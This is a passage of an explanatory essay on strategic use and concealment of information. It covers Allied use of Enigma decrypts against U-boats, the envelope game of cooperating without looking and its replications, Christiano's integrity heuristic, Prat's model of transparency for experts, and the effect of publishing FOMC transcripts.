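To test the predictions, Oehlen collected 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to May 1945 and used software to extract names, times and references to positions. When checked against 100 messages he had coded by hand, the software found 42 of the 47 position reports and reported no false ones. It wrongly assigned four messages to a captain named Josef Will because they contained the verb "will". Oehlen matched the messages to 676 U-boats, the ships they sank and what happened to each boat.

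For each day, he compared the boats whose positions the Allies had read with boats on patrol whose positions they had not read that day or in the previous five days. He followed both groups from five days before to five days after, then pooled the comparisons for all days, a method economists call a stacked event study. He kept comparison boats that gave away their positions later in the window. Sunken boats send no messages, so dropping boats that later gave away their positions would have made the share of sunken boats in the comparison group too high.

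Before the position reports, the gap in ships sunk between the two groups was steady. Afterwards, located boats sank 0.72 fewer ships per 100 days on patrol than the comparison implied, and the effect lasted at least five days. This is a fall of about 80 per cent from the average for all boats, which was 0.89, or 92 per cent from the lower average in the pooled comparison. The located boats' chance of surviving the five days fell by only 1.1 percentage points, which means the Allies sank about one extra U-boat for every 90 position messages.

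A captain who reports a convoy may be about to attack it, which is dangerous whether or not anyone reads the message. Leaving out messages that mentioned a convoy changed the effects little, to 0.69 ships and 0.9 points. Located boats were also farther west than the others, and the risks there may have been different. When Oehlen weighted the comparison group to match the located boats on position, experience and past success, the effects were 0.55 to 0.68 ships and 0.9 to 1.3 points. Removing comparison boats that were close to a located one raised the effect on survival to as much as 1.4 points, perhaps because a search for one boat also endangered its neighbours.

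These checks don't fully deal with a captain who reports his position because he is out of torpedoes and going home. He would sink fewer ships afterwards even if nobody had read his message. Messages without a position, including reports on fuel, had almost no effect on the number of ships U-boats sank. This is somewhat reassuring, though a boat on its way home might be especially likely to give its position.

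Oehlen's other comparison uses a German rule that operators changed the inner part of the Enigma settings only on odd calendar dates. On even dates the codebreakers could reuse what they had found the day before, and they broke the code about eight hours sooner. The average time to break it was 30 hours. U-boats hit 0.17 fewer merchant ships a day on even dates, a drop equal to 23 per cent of the average, but U-boat losses did not clearly differ.

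But U-boats also hit 0.12 fewer ships on even dates when the Allies couldn't read the code at all. Oehlen points out that this difference is not statistically significant and is only 6 per cent of the much higher losses in those periods. The estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish from 0.17, so comparing dates adds little to the event study.

### Restraint or lack of means

If the Allies rerouted ships freely but attacked U-boats sparingly, we would expect codebreaking to have a large effect on the number of ships U-boats sank and a small effect on the U-boats' own survival. We would expect the same result if U-boats were easy to avoid and hard to sink.

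The American pursuit of U-860 in 1944 shows how hard it could be to find a U-boat even with the help of decrypts. An escort carrier and four destroyers left Brazil to intercept the boat after a decrypt revealed where it was heading. It radioed its exact position on 9 June, and the codebreakers read the message the next day, but the carrier's aircraft didn't sight it until 15 June. It might still have escaped if the captain hadn't resurfaced to give his gunners more practice. Earlier in the war, the Allies had fewer means of acting on decrypts. Hinsley writes that their successful offensive of 1943 would have been impossible without air cover over the mid-Atlantic, better radar and carrier groups to hunt U-boats.

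The effect on survival is also larger than it looks. Fewer than 4 per cent of the boats in the pooled comparison sank within the five days, so an extra 1.1 percentage points was a substantial increase in risk.

Oehlen looks for signs of Allied restraint by examining which U-boats were sunk. Reading a U-boat's position reduced its chance of survival by 1.9 points if its captain was in the more successful half, and hardly at all otherwise. If every attack risked revealing that the code was broken, it made sense to save attacks for the most dangerous captains. But, as Oehlen acknowledges, a navy short of ships and aircraft would choose the same targets. He also knows of no historical reference to choosing targets by captain, although the Allies kept records on individual captains and did single out the submarines that refuelled other U-boats. The more successful captains may also have been those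 in busy waters, where there were more ships to sink and Allied escorts and aircraft were closer.

Decrypting a U-boat's position also reduced its chance of survival more in 1944 and 1945 than in the first part of the period, as the model predicts. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the American U-boat tracking room, recalled taking greater risks of exposing the source late in the war, when a quick victory had become imperative. Oehlen accepts that better radar and air cover may have contributed to the difference.

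Faster codebreaking probably also made the late-war effect larger. According to Beesly and colleagues, delays reached ten days in early 1943 and three weeks that July, but rarely exceeded 24 hours in 1944. Information more than 48 hours old was often useful only as background, so a long delay could protect a U-boat even from commanders who wanted to attack it. But in the second half of 1944, most U-boats acquired a breathing tube that let them stay submerged, and sightings by aircraft fell almost to zero. This should have made the late-war effect smaller.

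The best evidence for restraint comes from comparing British and American waters. In the zone that Oehlen assigns to the British, east of a line at about 6 degrees west, reading a U-boat's position had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on whether it survived. Most of the overall effect came from the American zone. Reading positions reduced the number of ships U-boats sank by about the same amount in both zones, so the British don't seem to have had worse information. A shortage of aircraft doesn't explain the difference well either, because British waters were closer to airfields.

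According to HistoryNet, Knowles saw during a visit to London that his British counterpart, Rodger Winn, and Winn's superiors used decrypts sparingly. Knowles later described his own approach as more aggressive and spoke of "quite a difference in philosophy".

But the zones only roughly separate the two navies. Oehlen drew the line at the easternmost place where American forces sank a U-boat, so the American zone also includes waters where British forces operated. Heavy air patrols near Britain would also have endangered every U-boat there, whether or not the Allies had decrypted its position. That would reduce the measured effect of decryption even if the British never held back.

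The Admiralty's directive and the officers' recollections leave little doubt that commanders sometimes held back from attacking. Oehlen's comparisons make it likely that this affected which U-boats survived, but they can't show how much of the small overall effect came from restraint. A record of the attacks that commanders considered and rejected would help more than dividing the same data again.

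### What the secret saved and what caution cost

Oehlen counts 7,443 occasions on which a decrypt revealed a U-boat's position. Using a rate of 0.72 ships per 100 days and allowing six days for each occasion, he calculates that rerouting saved about 322 ships. He adds 99 ships that U-boats would have sunk if decrypts had not led to the U-boats' destruction. This second figure comes from a simulation without those U-boat losses, in which about six more U-boats were on patrol on an average day.

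U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in the period, so the 421 saved were about 40 per cent of potential losses. Oehlen also compares German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones, for which the Allies' access to messages did not change in December 1942, and finds a fall of 32 per cent over the following months. The simulation ignores the special importance of the refuelling submarines, which lowers its estimate of ships saved. It also ignores the smaller number of merchant ships that would have remained after heavier losses, which raises the estimate.

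Oehlen estimates that about 80 more ships would have survived if the Allies had sunk located U-boats as effectively from the beginning as they did in 1944 and 1945. That later success came partly from better equipment and faster codebreaking, so bolder orders alone might have saved fewer ships.

The estimate also assumes that the Germans would have kept the same cipher system. Suppose bold attacks would have saved 501 ships if the code lasted and none if the Germans replaced it immediately. Caution saved 421, so it was the better policy if bold attacks would have added more than a 16 per cent chance of immediate replacement.

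### The story of Coventry

The best-known story about protecting the source concerns the German air raid on Coventry in November 1940. In *Bodyguard of Lies*, Anthony Cave Brown claimed that the British knew about the raid from Enigma and chose not to act on the warning. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this, arguing that Coventry was not "a deliberately martyred city".

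The codebreakers broke the German air force's most frequently used key on 22 May 1940, according to Gilbert (2013), so the dates alone don't rule the story out. Deutsch believed that decrypts often gave the targets of raids during the Battle of Britain, in the summer and autumn of that year, but he called any assessment tentative until the documents were available. Hinsley, who wrote after some of the documents had become available, found "no substance" in claims that Ultra was of value in that battle or in the bombing of British cities that followed. If he is right, Enigma gave the British no useful warning that they could have chosen to ignore.

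The story does fit the theory. Evacuating a city on the right night would have been conspicuous, and in 1940 the broken code had years of use ahead of it. In Oehlen's model, an agent should show the most restraint under those conditions. The fit may make the story easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that the British had a warning and ignored it.

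## Looking at the cost of a favour while someone watches

The Allies could read German messages without the Germans seeing them do it, so only acting on the messages could reveal that they were reading them. In everyday life, people often see each other gathering information. Suppose a colleague asks you to proofread a paper and you ask how many pages it has. He learns something about you from the question, before you agree or refuse.

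*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game in which an agent can lose by checking what a favour would cost her, even though checking is free. Good's theorem, that free information never harms a lone decision-maker on average, doesn't apply to her because her partner sees her look and responds.

### The envelope game

Each round of the two-player game begins with a sealed envelope containing a note of how much player 1 would get by defecting. She chooses whether to open it, and then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to stay or leave for good. If he stays, there is another round with probability $w$.

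If player 1 cooperates, she gets $a$ and player 2 gets $b$. If she defects, she gets a low temptation $c_l$ with probability $p$ and a high one $c_h$ otherwise, while he gets $d$, which is negative. Both temptations are larger than $a$, so she would always defect if they met only once.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are 1, $d$ is −5 and $w$ is 0.8. The temptation is 2 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. If player 2 never leaves, the relationship lasts five rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth $a/(1-w)=5$ to player 1 and the same to player 2. A partner who cooperated only when the temptation was low would give player 2 an average of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 a round, which is worse than having no partner.

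Suppose first that player 2 leaves if she looks or defects. If she never looks and always cooperates, she gets 5. If she defects without looking, she gets the average temptation, which is 4, and he leaves. Opening the envelope doesn't improve on this. He will leave anyway, so she might as well take whatever the note offers, which is again 4 on average. She therefore keeps cooperating without looking if

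$$\frac{a}{1-w}\;\ge\;p\,c_l+(1-p)\,c_h .$$

Now suppose player 2 doesn't mind if she looks, and leaves only if she defects. She opens the envelope and finds a 12. Cooperating would bring her 1 now and an average of 4 from later rounds, so she defects. For her to cooperate whatever she finds, the relationship has to be worth at least the largest temptation:

$$\frac{a}{1-w}\;\ge\;c_h .$$

In the example, the relationship is worth 5, more than the average temptation of 4 but much less than the largest one, so cooperation can last only if she doesn't look.

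| Chance of another round | Value of the relationship | Can she cooperate without looking? | Can she cooperate after looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | No | No |
| 80% | 5 | Yes | No |
| 90% | 10 | Yes | No |
| 95% | 20 | Yes | Yes |

There is always another equilibrium, in which player 1 defects at once and player 2 always leaves. Hoffman and colleagues find no others among strategies that neither randomise nor change from round to round. If the note lay in plain view, only this equilibrium of mutual distrust would remain in the example. Player 1 would get 4 instead of 5, so the information is worth −1 to her. Player 2 would lose 10, getting −5 instead of 5.

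Looking does no harm if the relationship is valuable enough, as in the last row of the table. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who would never gain enough from a single deal to risk losing you. Looking also does no harm if player 2 can tolerate occasional defections. If a defection left him with −3 instead of −5, he would still average 0.2 a round with a partner who cooperated only when the temptation was low, so he would have no reason to leave her for looking.

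### Why the partner should care

If player 1 could bind herself to cooperate whatever the note said, she could open the envelope safely. Leaving it sealed achieves the same thing without any commitment. She doesn't have to choose a policy in advance, because her best act in each round is to leave it sealed and cooperate.

It is less obvious why player 2 should leave someone who looked and then cooperated, since she has done him no harm. Hoffman and colleagues answer that his threat to leave can be credible. Once she has looked, both players can expect her to defect from then on, so leaving is his best reply. If there is even a small chance that a partner will look, he does better to pay attention to whether she does.

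Few people reason this way about their friends, so Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which strategies spread when they earn more. They ran 10,000 random starting mixtures for each of 50 values of $a$ and recorded the strategies in use after 1,000 generations. Some populations settled on distrust and others on cooperating without looking. When the relationship was valuable enough, some settled on a mixture of players who looked and players who didn't, with partners who left only after a defection.

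Not looking survives as a strategy only if enough partners object to looking. In the numerical example, someone who looks and cooperates only when the temptation is low earns an average of 3.2 with a partner who objects to looking and 8.9 with one who leaves only after a defection. Looking is therefore the better strategy unless more than 68 per cent of partners object to it.

Hoffman and colleagues use the model to explain, among other things, why friends dislike it when someone keeps count of favours, why suggesting a prenuptial agreement can damage an engagement, and why voters distrust politicians who consult pollsters before taking a position. The model fits these cases, but so do simpler explanations. For instance, a person who suggests a prenuptial agreement may already have doubts about the marriage, and the suggestion would then be bad news even if nobody objected to calculation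 itself.

### Pretending not to look

Player 1 would do best to look in secret. She could then cooperate when the temptation was 2, defect when it was 12, and earn 8.9. Looking openly lowers her payoff by 1, while looking without player 2's knowledge raises it by 3.9. But if player 2 suspects that she peeks, a sealed envelope no longer reassures him.

Hoffman and colleagues therefore assume that nobody can look at the cost of a favour while appearing not to. They mention slower replies, wider pupils, a faster heartbeat and the questions people ask as signs that someone is looking. They admit that nobody has shown this for love, one of their main examples, and that people might learn to display love while still counting the cost.

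Player 2 doesn't need to catch every peek. Let $q$ be the chance that he notices one. A peek earns player 1 an average of 3.2 in the current round. The relationship then continues only if the temptation was low, he missed the peek and there is another round. Peeking doesn't pay if

$$3.2+0.8\times0.8\,(1-q)\times5\le5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\ge0.44 .$$

The 44 per cent figure is lower than 68 per cent because someone who keeps peeking risks discovery again in every round. Noticing 44 per cent of peeks may be realistic when a friend has to ask about the cost, but it is much less so when she can find out beforehand. For example, a colleague who has already seen how long your paper is can agree to read it without hesitating.

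In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) studied what happens when people can fake a good motive. Their subjects first chose between a generous and a mean way of dividing money. Only some knew that a trust game would follow and that their choice might matter in it. Before the trust game, some subjects could only reveal or conceal their real choice, while others could claim whatever they liked. Generosity won the most trust when the subject hadn't known it would matter later and couldn't lie about it. Mean subjects lied when they could, then betrayed the people who trusted them.

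### Do people look less when someone is watching?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In their first experiment, people chose whether to see the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the second, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. They reported that people calculated less when others could see how they decided, that observers placed more trust in people who cooperated without calculating, and that those people were more trustworthy.

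Holzmeister and colleagues, whose project also retested the study of people who hide personal information, randomly selected this paper for replication, then randomly selected one of its experiments. They retested a single result from that experiment with 1,826 participants, compared with the original 735. They found no significant effect, and the new estimate differed from the original by more than chance would easily explain. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the paper's outcome as "failed". That label is too broad, because one failed test can't settle the paper's three separate claims.

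In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) tested the three claims separately. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the plan before they collected any data. They planned for 13,060 participants in five experiments and recruited 13,073.

In the first experiment, participants were told that one person had entrusted all his money to another, who kept everything. Both people were fictitious. Player A had 10 pence and could spend some of it to give the victim 15 pence. She knew that helping would cost her between 0 and 10 pence, and she could check the exact cost, which was always 5 pence, before deciding.

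Player B then had 10 pence of his own and could send any part of it to player A. The experimenters tripled what he sent, and she decided what share to return. The amount he sent measured his trust in her, and the share she returned measured how trustworthy she was. In half of the pairs, player B could consider whether she had checked the price. In the other half, he could consider only whether she had helped.

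Other participants could punish the person who had kept the money, and they too could choose whether to check the price. In another experiment, player A knew the price of helping and could check how much good the help would do.

| What player A could check | Checked when this was hidden | Checked when observed | Sent to those who acted without checking | Sent to those who checked and acted | Returned by those who acted without checking | Returned by those who checked and acted |
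|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her cost of helping | 78% | 69% | 63.4% | 60.6% | 48.7% | 43.5% |
| Her cost of punishing | 67% | 54% | 48.8% | 51.5% | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| The effect of her help | 83% | 78% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 48.2% | 45.4% |

Two of the three claims about helping are well supported when the measure is whether people check the cost. People checked less when observed, and those who helped without checking returned more money. Both differences would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

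The evidence that observers trust such helpers more is weaker. The difference of 2.8 percentage points was not statistically significant in the full sample (p = 0.13). It rose to 5.6 points and became significant (p = 0.04) among participants who answered at least seven of eight comprehension questions correctly. A secondary Bayesian analysis also favoured an effect in the full sample. In *Helping and Punishing Without a Second Thought*, a post about the project, the researchers write that they "largely replicated" the earlier findings. That description fits the results on how people behaved but somewhat overstates the evidence on how observers judged them.

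Observers cared much more about whether player A had helped than about whether A had checked the price. They sent about 61 per cent of their money to helpers who had checked and 30 per cent to non-helpers who had checked. This gap is about eleven times as large as the one between helpers who had checked and those who hadn't.

For punishment, only the first claim holds. People checked the price less when observed, but observers didn't reward them for it, possibly because punishing harms someone and doing it without hesitation can look careless or spiteful. Observers sent slightly more to punishers who had checked, though the difference could easily be chance. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger as punishing without looking at the cost, and they say its purpose is to deter people. This experiment measured only trust, so it couldn't test whether anger deters people.

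The evidence about quick decisions is weaker. Engeler and Raihani timed decisions to punish but not decisions to help, so they didn't retest the second experiment by Jordan and colleagues. Hoffman and colleagues also wanted to explain an earlier finding that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. A 2017 *Registered Replication Report* on that finding concluded that time pressure probably has no such effect. People who obeyed the time limit did give more, but this seems to be because more generous people were more likely to obey it.

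### Two ways that not looking can earn trust

In the envelope game, every player 1 is alike. Player 2 can trust her when the envelope stays sealed because she doesn't see a temptation she would give in to. In the experiments, player B never finds out whether player A would have refused at a higher price. He infers what type of person she is from her decision not to check, much as employers infer ability from education in Spence's model.

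For this to work, not checking has to cost a willing helper less than it costs a reluctant one. Suppose player A thinks every price from 0 to 10 pence is equally likely, and helping is worth $v$ pence to her, including the trust it earns. If she helps without checking, she will sometimes pay more than $v$, losing $(10-v)^2/20$ pence on average. That is 0.05 pence if $v$ is 9 and 1.25 pence if $v$ is 5.

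The reward for not checking was also small. An extra 2.8 per cent of player B's 10 pence becomes about 0.85 pence after tripling, and player A keeps roughly half of that. Not checking would be worthwhile for her only if she valued helping at about 7 pence or more. This could explain why more than two-thirds of people checked the price even when player B would know.

### Not checking who is watching

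A person who helps only when others are watching is also calculating. Hoffman and colleagues extend their model to cover this case by varying the chance of another round and having player 1 learn that chance when she looks.

Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that the temptation is always 3 and the note states only whether this round is the last, which is true one time in five. Without looking, player 1 compares 3 with a relationship worth 5 and cooperates. If she looks, she defects in the last round, because nobody can respond. Player 2 then averages −0.2 a round again and would rather not deal with her, so she can keep his trust only by not looking.

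On this account, people may help strangers they will never meet again because they have learned not to ask whether anyone will find out. Jordan and Rand (2019) add a simpler reason in *Signaling when no one is watching*. Reputation is usually at stake, and working out whether the present case is an exception takes time and effort and makes a person look calculating, so it can be better to assume that someone is watching. They distinguish this from the idea that a person who has checked and found herself alone should still allow for the chance that she is wrong.

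The researchers tested their account by looking at how people responded to selfishness in anonymous settings. Punishing a selfish person can show that you are trustworthy, but it shows less if you have already had a chance to share your own money. So if people behave as though others were watching even when they are alone, they should punish less after such a chance. In experiments with 6,076 participants, people did punish less. In other anonymous experiments, with 8,440 participants, people also reported less outrage after a chance to share. The chance to share affected private punishment most among people who deliberated less, which fits the idea that people were following a rule of thumb.

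These results suggest that concern for reputation affects what people do when nobody can see them. They don't show that people avoid finding out whether they are alone, because the experiments were anonymous throughout. They also don't show whether the habit exists to save effort or to earn trust.

### Deciding as if others will know

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano (2016) turned a similar idea into advice. He chooses the act whose consequences he likes best, but he pretends that choosing it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If a friend has told him a secret, he considers passing it on as if the friend had known he would. The friend would then probably never have told him, so he chooses as if the friend were still deciding whether to tell him.

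In the envelope game, this rule would let player 1 look without harm. If she found a 12, she would imagine that player 2 had known she would defect, and she would cooperate to protect a relationship worth 5. But this works only if player 2 knows that she follows the rule. If he can see only whether she opens the envelope, she still does better to leave it sealed.

The rule doesn't require complete honesty. Christiano says he will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret, whereas the CIA would neither confirm nor deny. He thinks this is consistent with integrity because people can predict it from what he has written.

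A private decision doesn't cause everyone to know about it, but Christiano argues that treating people's opinion of him as if his choice determined it should still lead to roughly the same decision as weighing how they actually form that opinion. He says they rely on his past conduct, the conduct of people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he would do, and their reading of his character. In his view, each of these gives him some reason to act well, and together they account for their whole opinion.

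This argument is persuasive for old friends, who know Christiano well, but less so for strangers. A stranger's opinion of him may rest almost entirely on experience with other people, which his choice today can't change. Christiano answers that similar people tend to decide alike, so his choice is linked to theirs. He acknowledges that some of his reasons count only because he uses updateless decision theory. A causal decision theorist would ignore the link and give the stranger's opinion less weight.

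Christiano also argues that a small chance of discovery matters more than it seems. Suppose Alice has a 50 per cent chance of catching Bob if he cheats one way and a 5 per cent chance if he cheats another way. Christiano expects her to react about ten times as strongly if she catches him cheating the second way, partly because a rarer penalty must be larger to deter him equally, and partly because she has less evidence about how he behaves when she is unlikely to catch him. Bob's expected loss would then be about the same either way.

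The argument works only up to a point. If catching Bob at the first kind of cheating raises Alice's belief that he is dishonest from 10 to 60 per cent, nothing could raise it ten times as much. She would have to make up the rest of the difference by treating him more harshly, and there are limits to what she can do to him. When the chance of discovery is one in a million, Bob needs some other reason to care about acting well.

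A critic in the comments on Christiano's *Integrity for consequentialists* objects that an ideal agent would simply count the real effects of each act on what people think. The critic allows that ordinary people need rules of thumb, but says Christiano hasn't shown that his is the best one. Christiano accepts that his arguments "aren't totally tight". About six years after writing the post, he still broadly endorsed it, though he was less convinced and more reluctant to retaliate against people who had wronged him.

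*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a 2022 essay, raises a difficulty closer to the envelope game. People trust someone who hates lying more than someone who avoids lies to protect her reputation. They may likewise distrust a person who keeps her word only because she has calculated that integrity benefits her, since she is still looking at the cost and might later reach a different answer.

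### When not looking does harm

Someone who never looks will sometimes do a favour she ought to refuse. When the envelope holds a 12, cooperation gives the two players a total of 2, while defection gives them 12 − 5 = 7. Player 1 could defect, pay player 2 the 6 he lost, and still be 5 better off than if she had cooperated. Friends often do something like this when they accept a good excuse and expect the other person to make up for it. But they have to be able to check the excuse, or player 1 could claim a 12 every time.

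Hoffman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to taboos, which often forbid people even to consider a trade-off. They argue that policies such as a ban on euthanasia are too strict for society's good, because their advocates gain trust while everyone bears the downsides. This conclusion holds only if the model is the main explanation for the ban, which may have other justifications. They also predict that taboos will be most common where temptations are rare but large and giving in does serious harm, and they note that nobody has yet shown this.

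A more recent model, in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026), suggests that displays of trustworthiness needn't do any good. In the model, people earn trust by contributing to a shared project, and observers learn from the contribution because it is costly. None of the conditions for an equilibrium depend on whether the contribution benefits the public. The same display can therefore persist when it helps nobody, as with some tests of loyalty, and observers may demand it even from people who say they have a legitimate excuse.

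One remedy is to choose carefully which consequences to ignore. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that voters want a politician to consider how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect her chances of re-election. By the same reasoning, a friend who asks to borrow your car should mind if you ask what the trip will cost you, but not if you ask whether anyone could get hurt. Engeler and Raihani's results neither support nor contradict this. Observers trusted helpers slightly less when the helpers had checked how much good their help would do, but neither this difference nor the one for checking the price was significant in the full sample.

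Christiano's rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on who the observers are. In *Taking integrity literally*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (not Moshe Hoffman of the envelope game) imagines someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If she imagined her neighbours learning what kind of person hides fugitives, their disapproval would count as a reason to give the family up. Christiano replied that she need only imagine them learning how she would act if she opposed the regime, not that she does oppose it. Hoffman answers that under the Nazis even having others believe that about her was dangerous, and that the neighbours' disappointment should carry almost no moral weight.

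He suggests separating the parts of a relationship where people are trying to inform each other from the parts where they have reason to conceal things. Player 1 leaves the envelope sealed because she and player 2 both gain from his trust. The person hiding the family has no such interest in being predictable to the police, and like the raider in the depot game, she should reveal as little as she can.

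## Experts whose decisions are put on record

In the envelope game, a player earns trust by leaving information unread. An expert may decline to act on good information she already has, because acting on it would make her look less able.

Suppose an adviser must choose between A and B, and A is the right choice 70 per cent of the time. Half of all advisers are able, which means they get a signal that is always right. The rest get a signal that is no better than a coin toss. No adviser knows which group she is in, and each cares only about how likely her employer thinks it is that she is able.

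An adviser of unknown ability gets a correct signal 75 per cent of the time. If her signal points to B, the chance that B is right is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.75}{0.3\times0.75+0.7\times0.25}=0.5625,$$

so she should choose B. But suppose her employer sees only her choice and expects advisers to follow their signals. Able advisers would then choose B 30 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent of the time. The employer would put the chance that she is able at 0.15/0.40, or 37.5 per cent, if she chose B, and at 0.35/0.60, or 58 per cent, if she chose A. She chooses A.

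Every adviser can reason this way, so in equilibrium they all choose A and the employer learns nothing about them. They are right 70 per cent of the time instead of 75. Advisers cannot follow their signals only some of the time either, because if their choices depended on their signals at all, one choice would earn a better rating and they would all switch to it. Choosing A is no harder for an adviser than choosing the alternative, so neither choice can prove ability the way education does in Spence's model.

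Now suppose the employer also learns whether the choice was right. If advisers follow their signals, an adviser who was right has a two-thirds chance of being able, and one who was wrong is certainly not able.

| What the employer sees | Expected rating if she chooses B | Expected rating if she chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Only her choice | 37.5% | 58% |
| Her choice and whether it was right | 37.5% | 29% |

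She now follows her signal, even though she still cares only about her rating. The employer doesn't need to learn the result every time. If the chance of learning it is $\lambda$, choosing A earns her an average rating of $0.583-0.292\lambda$, so she chooses B when $\lambda$ is at least five-sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

### Seeing the decision and seeing the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between observing an expert's action and observing its consequences. In his model, an employer who already sees the consequences can be worse off for also seeing the action.

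His numerical example can be retold with a fund manager. A boom and a slump are equally likely, and she must hold either shares, which are right in a boom, or bonds, which are right in a slump. Half of managers are able. They always recognise a coming boom, but when a slump is coming they can only guess. The other managers always guess. If managers follow their signals, an investor who sees both what a manager held and what the market did should rate her as follows.

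| Manager held | Chance she is able, after a boom | Chance she is able, after a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 67% | 50% |
| Bonds | 0% | 50% |

Holding shares never gives a manager a worse rating than holding bonds, and after a boom it gives her a much better one. So a manager who expects a slump still buys shares. When all managers do this, they are right half the time and the investor can't tell them apart.

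If the investor sees only the fund's return, and so learns only whether the manager was right, the manager's best policy is to be right as often as possible. She follows her signal and is right 62.5 per cent of the time. The investor then rates a successful manager at 60 per cent and an unsuccessful one at 33 per cent. (Prat gives 40 per cent for failure, but the ratings have to average to the prior of one half.)

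Watching did no harm in the adviser's case because able advisers were better at recognising both A and B. Prat's condition makes this exact. Take the choice that is better news about ability when experts follow their signals, and let $p$ be the prior chance that it is right. Let $g_1$ be how much more often able experts than others get a correct signal when it is right, and $g_0$ the same difference when it is wrong. Let $c$ and $f$ be the chances that an expert of unknown ability gets a signal in its favour when it is right and when it is wrong. An expert whose decisions and results are both visible follows her signal if and only if

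$$\frac{p\,g_1}{c}\le\frac{(1-p)\,g_0}{f}.$$

Apart from a common factor, the left side is what an expert with the less impressive signal expects to gain by pretending to have the other one if the pretence turns out right, and the right side is what she expects to lose if it turns out wrong. For the adviser, the two sides are 0.47 and 0.6, so she is honest. For the fund manager, they are 0.33 and 0, because ability makes no difference in a slump and she loses nothing by betting wrongly on shares. If able managers mistook a slump for a boom at most a quarter of the time, instead of half, managers would follow their signals even when investors could see their holdings.

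When the condition holds, the employer should watch, because the expert behaves the same way and the employer learns more about her. When it fails, watching makes the expert's decisions worse, and the employer learns less about her ability.

Prat finds some support in a 1992 comparison of American funds. Professionals monitored pension funds closely and asked their managers to explain their strategies, while investors in mutual funds mostly looked at yearly returns. The pension funds still did worse. But the two kinds of fund have different clients and aims, so the comparison is only suggestive.

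Judging experts by results also has a drawback, because it rewards them for choosing whatever is most likely to be right, which may not be what their employer wants. If A were right 80 per cent of the time, an adviser with a signal for B would still think A more likely, at 57 per cent. But if wrongly choosing A did five times as much damage as wrongly choosing B, her employer would want her to choose B. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that when one error does more harm than the other, letting the employer observe consequences can make the employer worse off.

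Prat also assumes that experts don't know their own ability. If they do, the wish to seem able can lead to dissent instead of conformity. An able expert can use an unusual choice to show confidence, and one who knows she has no information may imitate her. Suppose the employer again sees only the choice between A and B, but advisers know whether they are able. Able advisers choose B 30 per cent of the time. If the others always chose A, the employer would take B as proof of ability, and they would all want to choose it. In equilibrium they choose B at random, also 30 per cent of the time. They are then right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if they always chose A.

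### What the Federal Reserve's members said in private

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Hansen, McMahon and Prat describe in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) how the committee's private discussions became public. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the tapes were then wiped. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

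Greenspan had warned Congress that if outsiders could read the transcripts, members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee would stop testing half-formed ideas on one another and the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could check this by comparing transcripts from before and after members knew that outsiders would read them.

Meade and Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) examines 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997. At each one, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members gave their views, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with the proposal. Members did so less often after 1993, even after allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reports a similar change in what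 members said about the likely direction of future policy.

Votes provide a useful check, because the Fed published them both before and after 1993. Meade and Stasavage found no change in how members voted, but found that members became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour, as we would expect if they were now withholding their objections.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers a longer period, with 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. It counts a member as disagreeing if her preferred rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time before the change and about 10 percentage points less often afterwards. Disagreement among the regional presidents fell by only about 2 to 4 points.

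These are comparisons between periods, and other things also changed in the 1990s. Figures in Calomiris (2020) imply that governors cast 204 of 373 formal dissents between 1957 and 1993 but only 4 of 76 between 1994 and 2013. Votes were public throughout, so publishing the transcripts can't directly explain the drop in governors' share. Calomiris suggests that members now settle awkward disagreements outside the meeting. If so, members may be raising some of the missing objections privately, and those objections could still affect policy.

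The University of Texas's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front to the chair's power. This could explain why members rarely dissent. But Greenspan was already powerful before 1993, so it explains a drop in dissent at that date only if his power grew at about the same time.

### Better preparation and less argument

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of publication from other changes by comparing newcomers with veterans. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so she has more to gain or lose from what they read. The comparison covers the years 1989 to 1997 and the 19 members who were in office when the transcripts came to light. They measured experience by years worked in the Federal Reserve.

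The researchers also divided each meeting into two parts. Members first describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared material, so harder work should show up in this part. The chairman then sets out his preferred policy and the others respond with less chance to prepare, which is when conformity should appear. A computer program sorted what members said into 40 topics, such as forecasts, financial markets and government spending.

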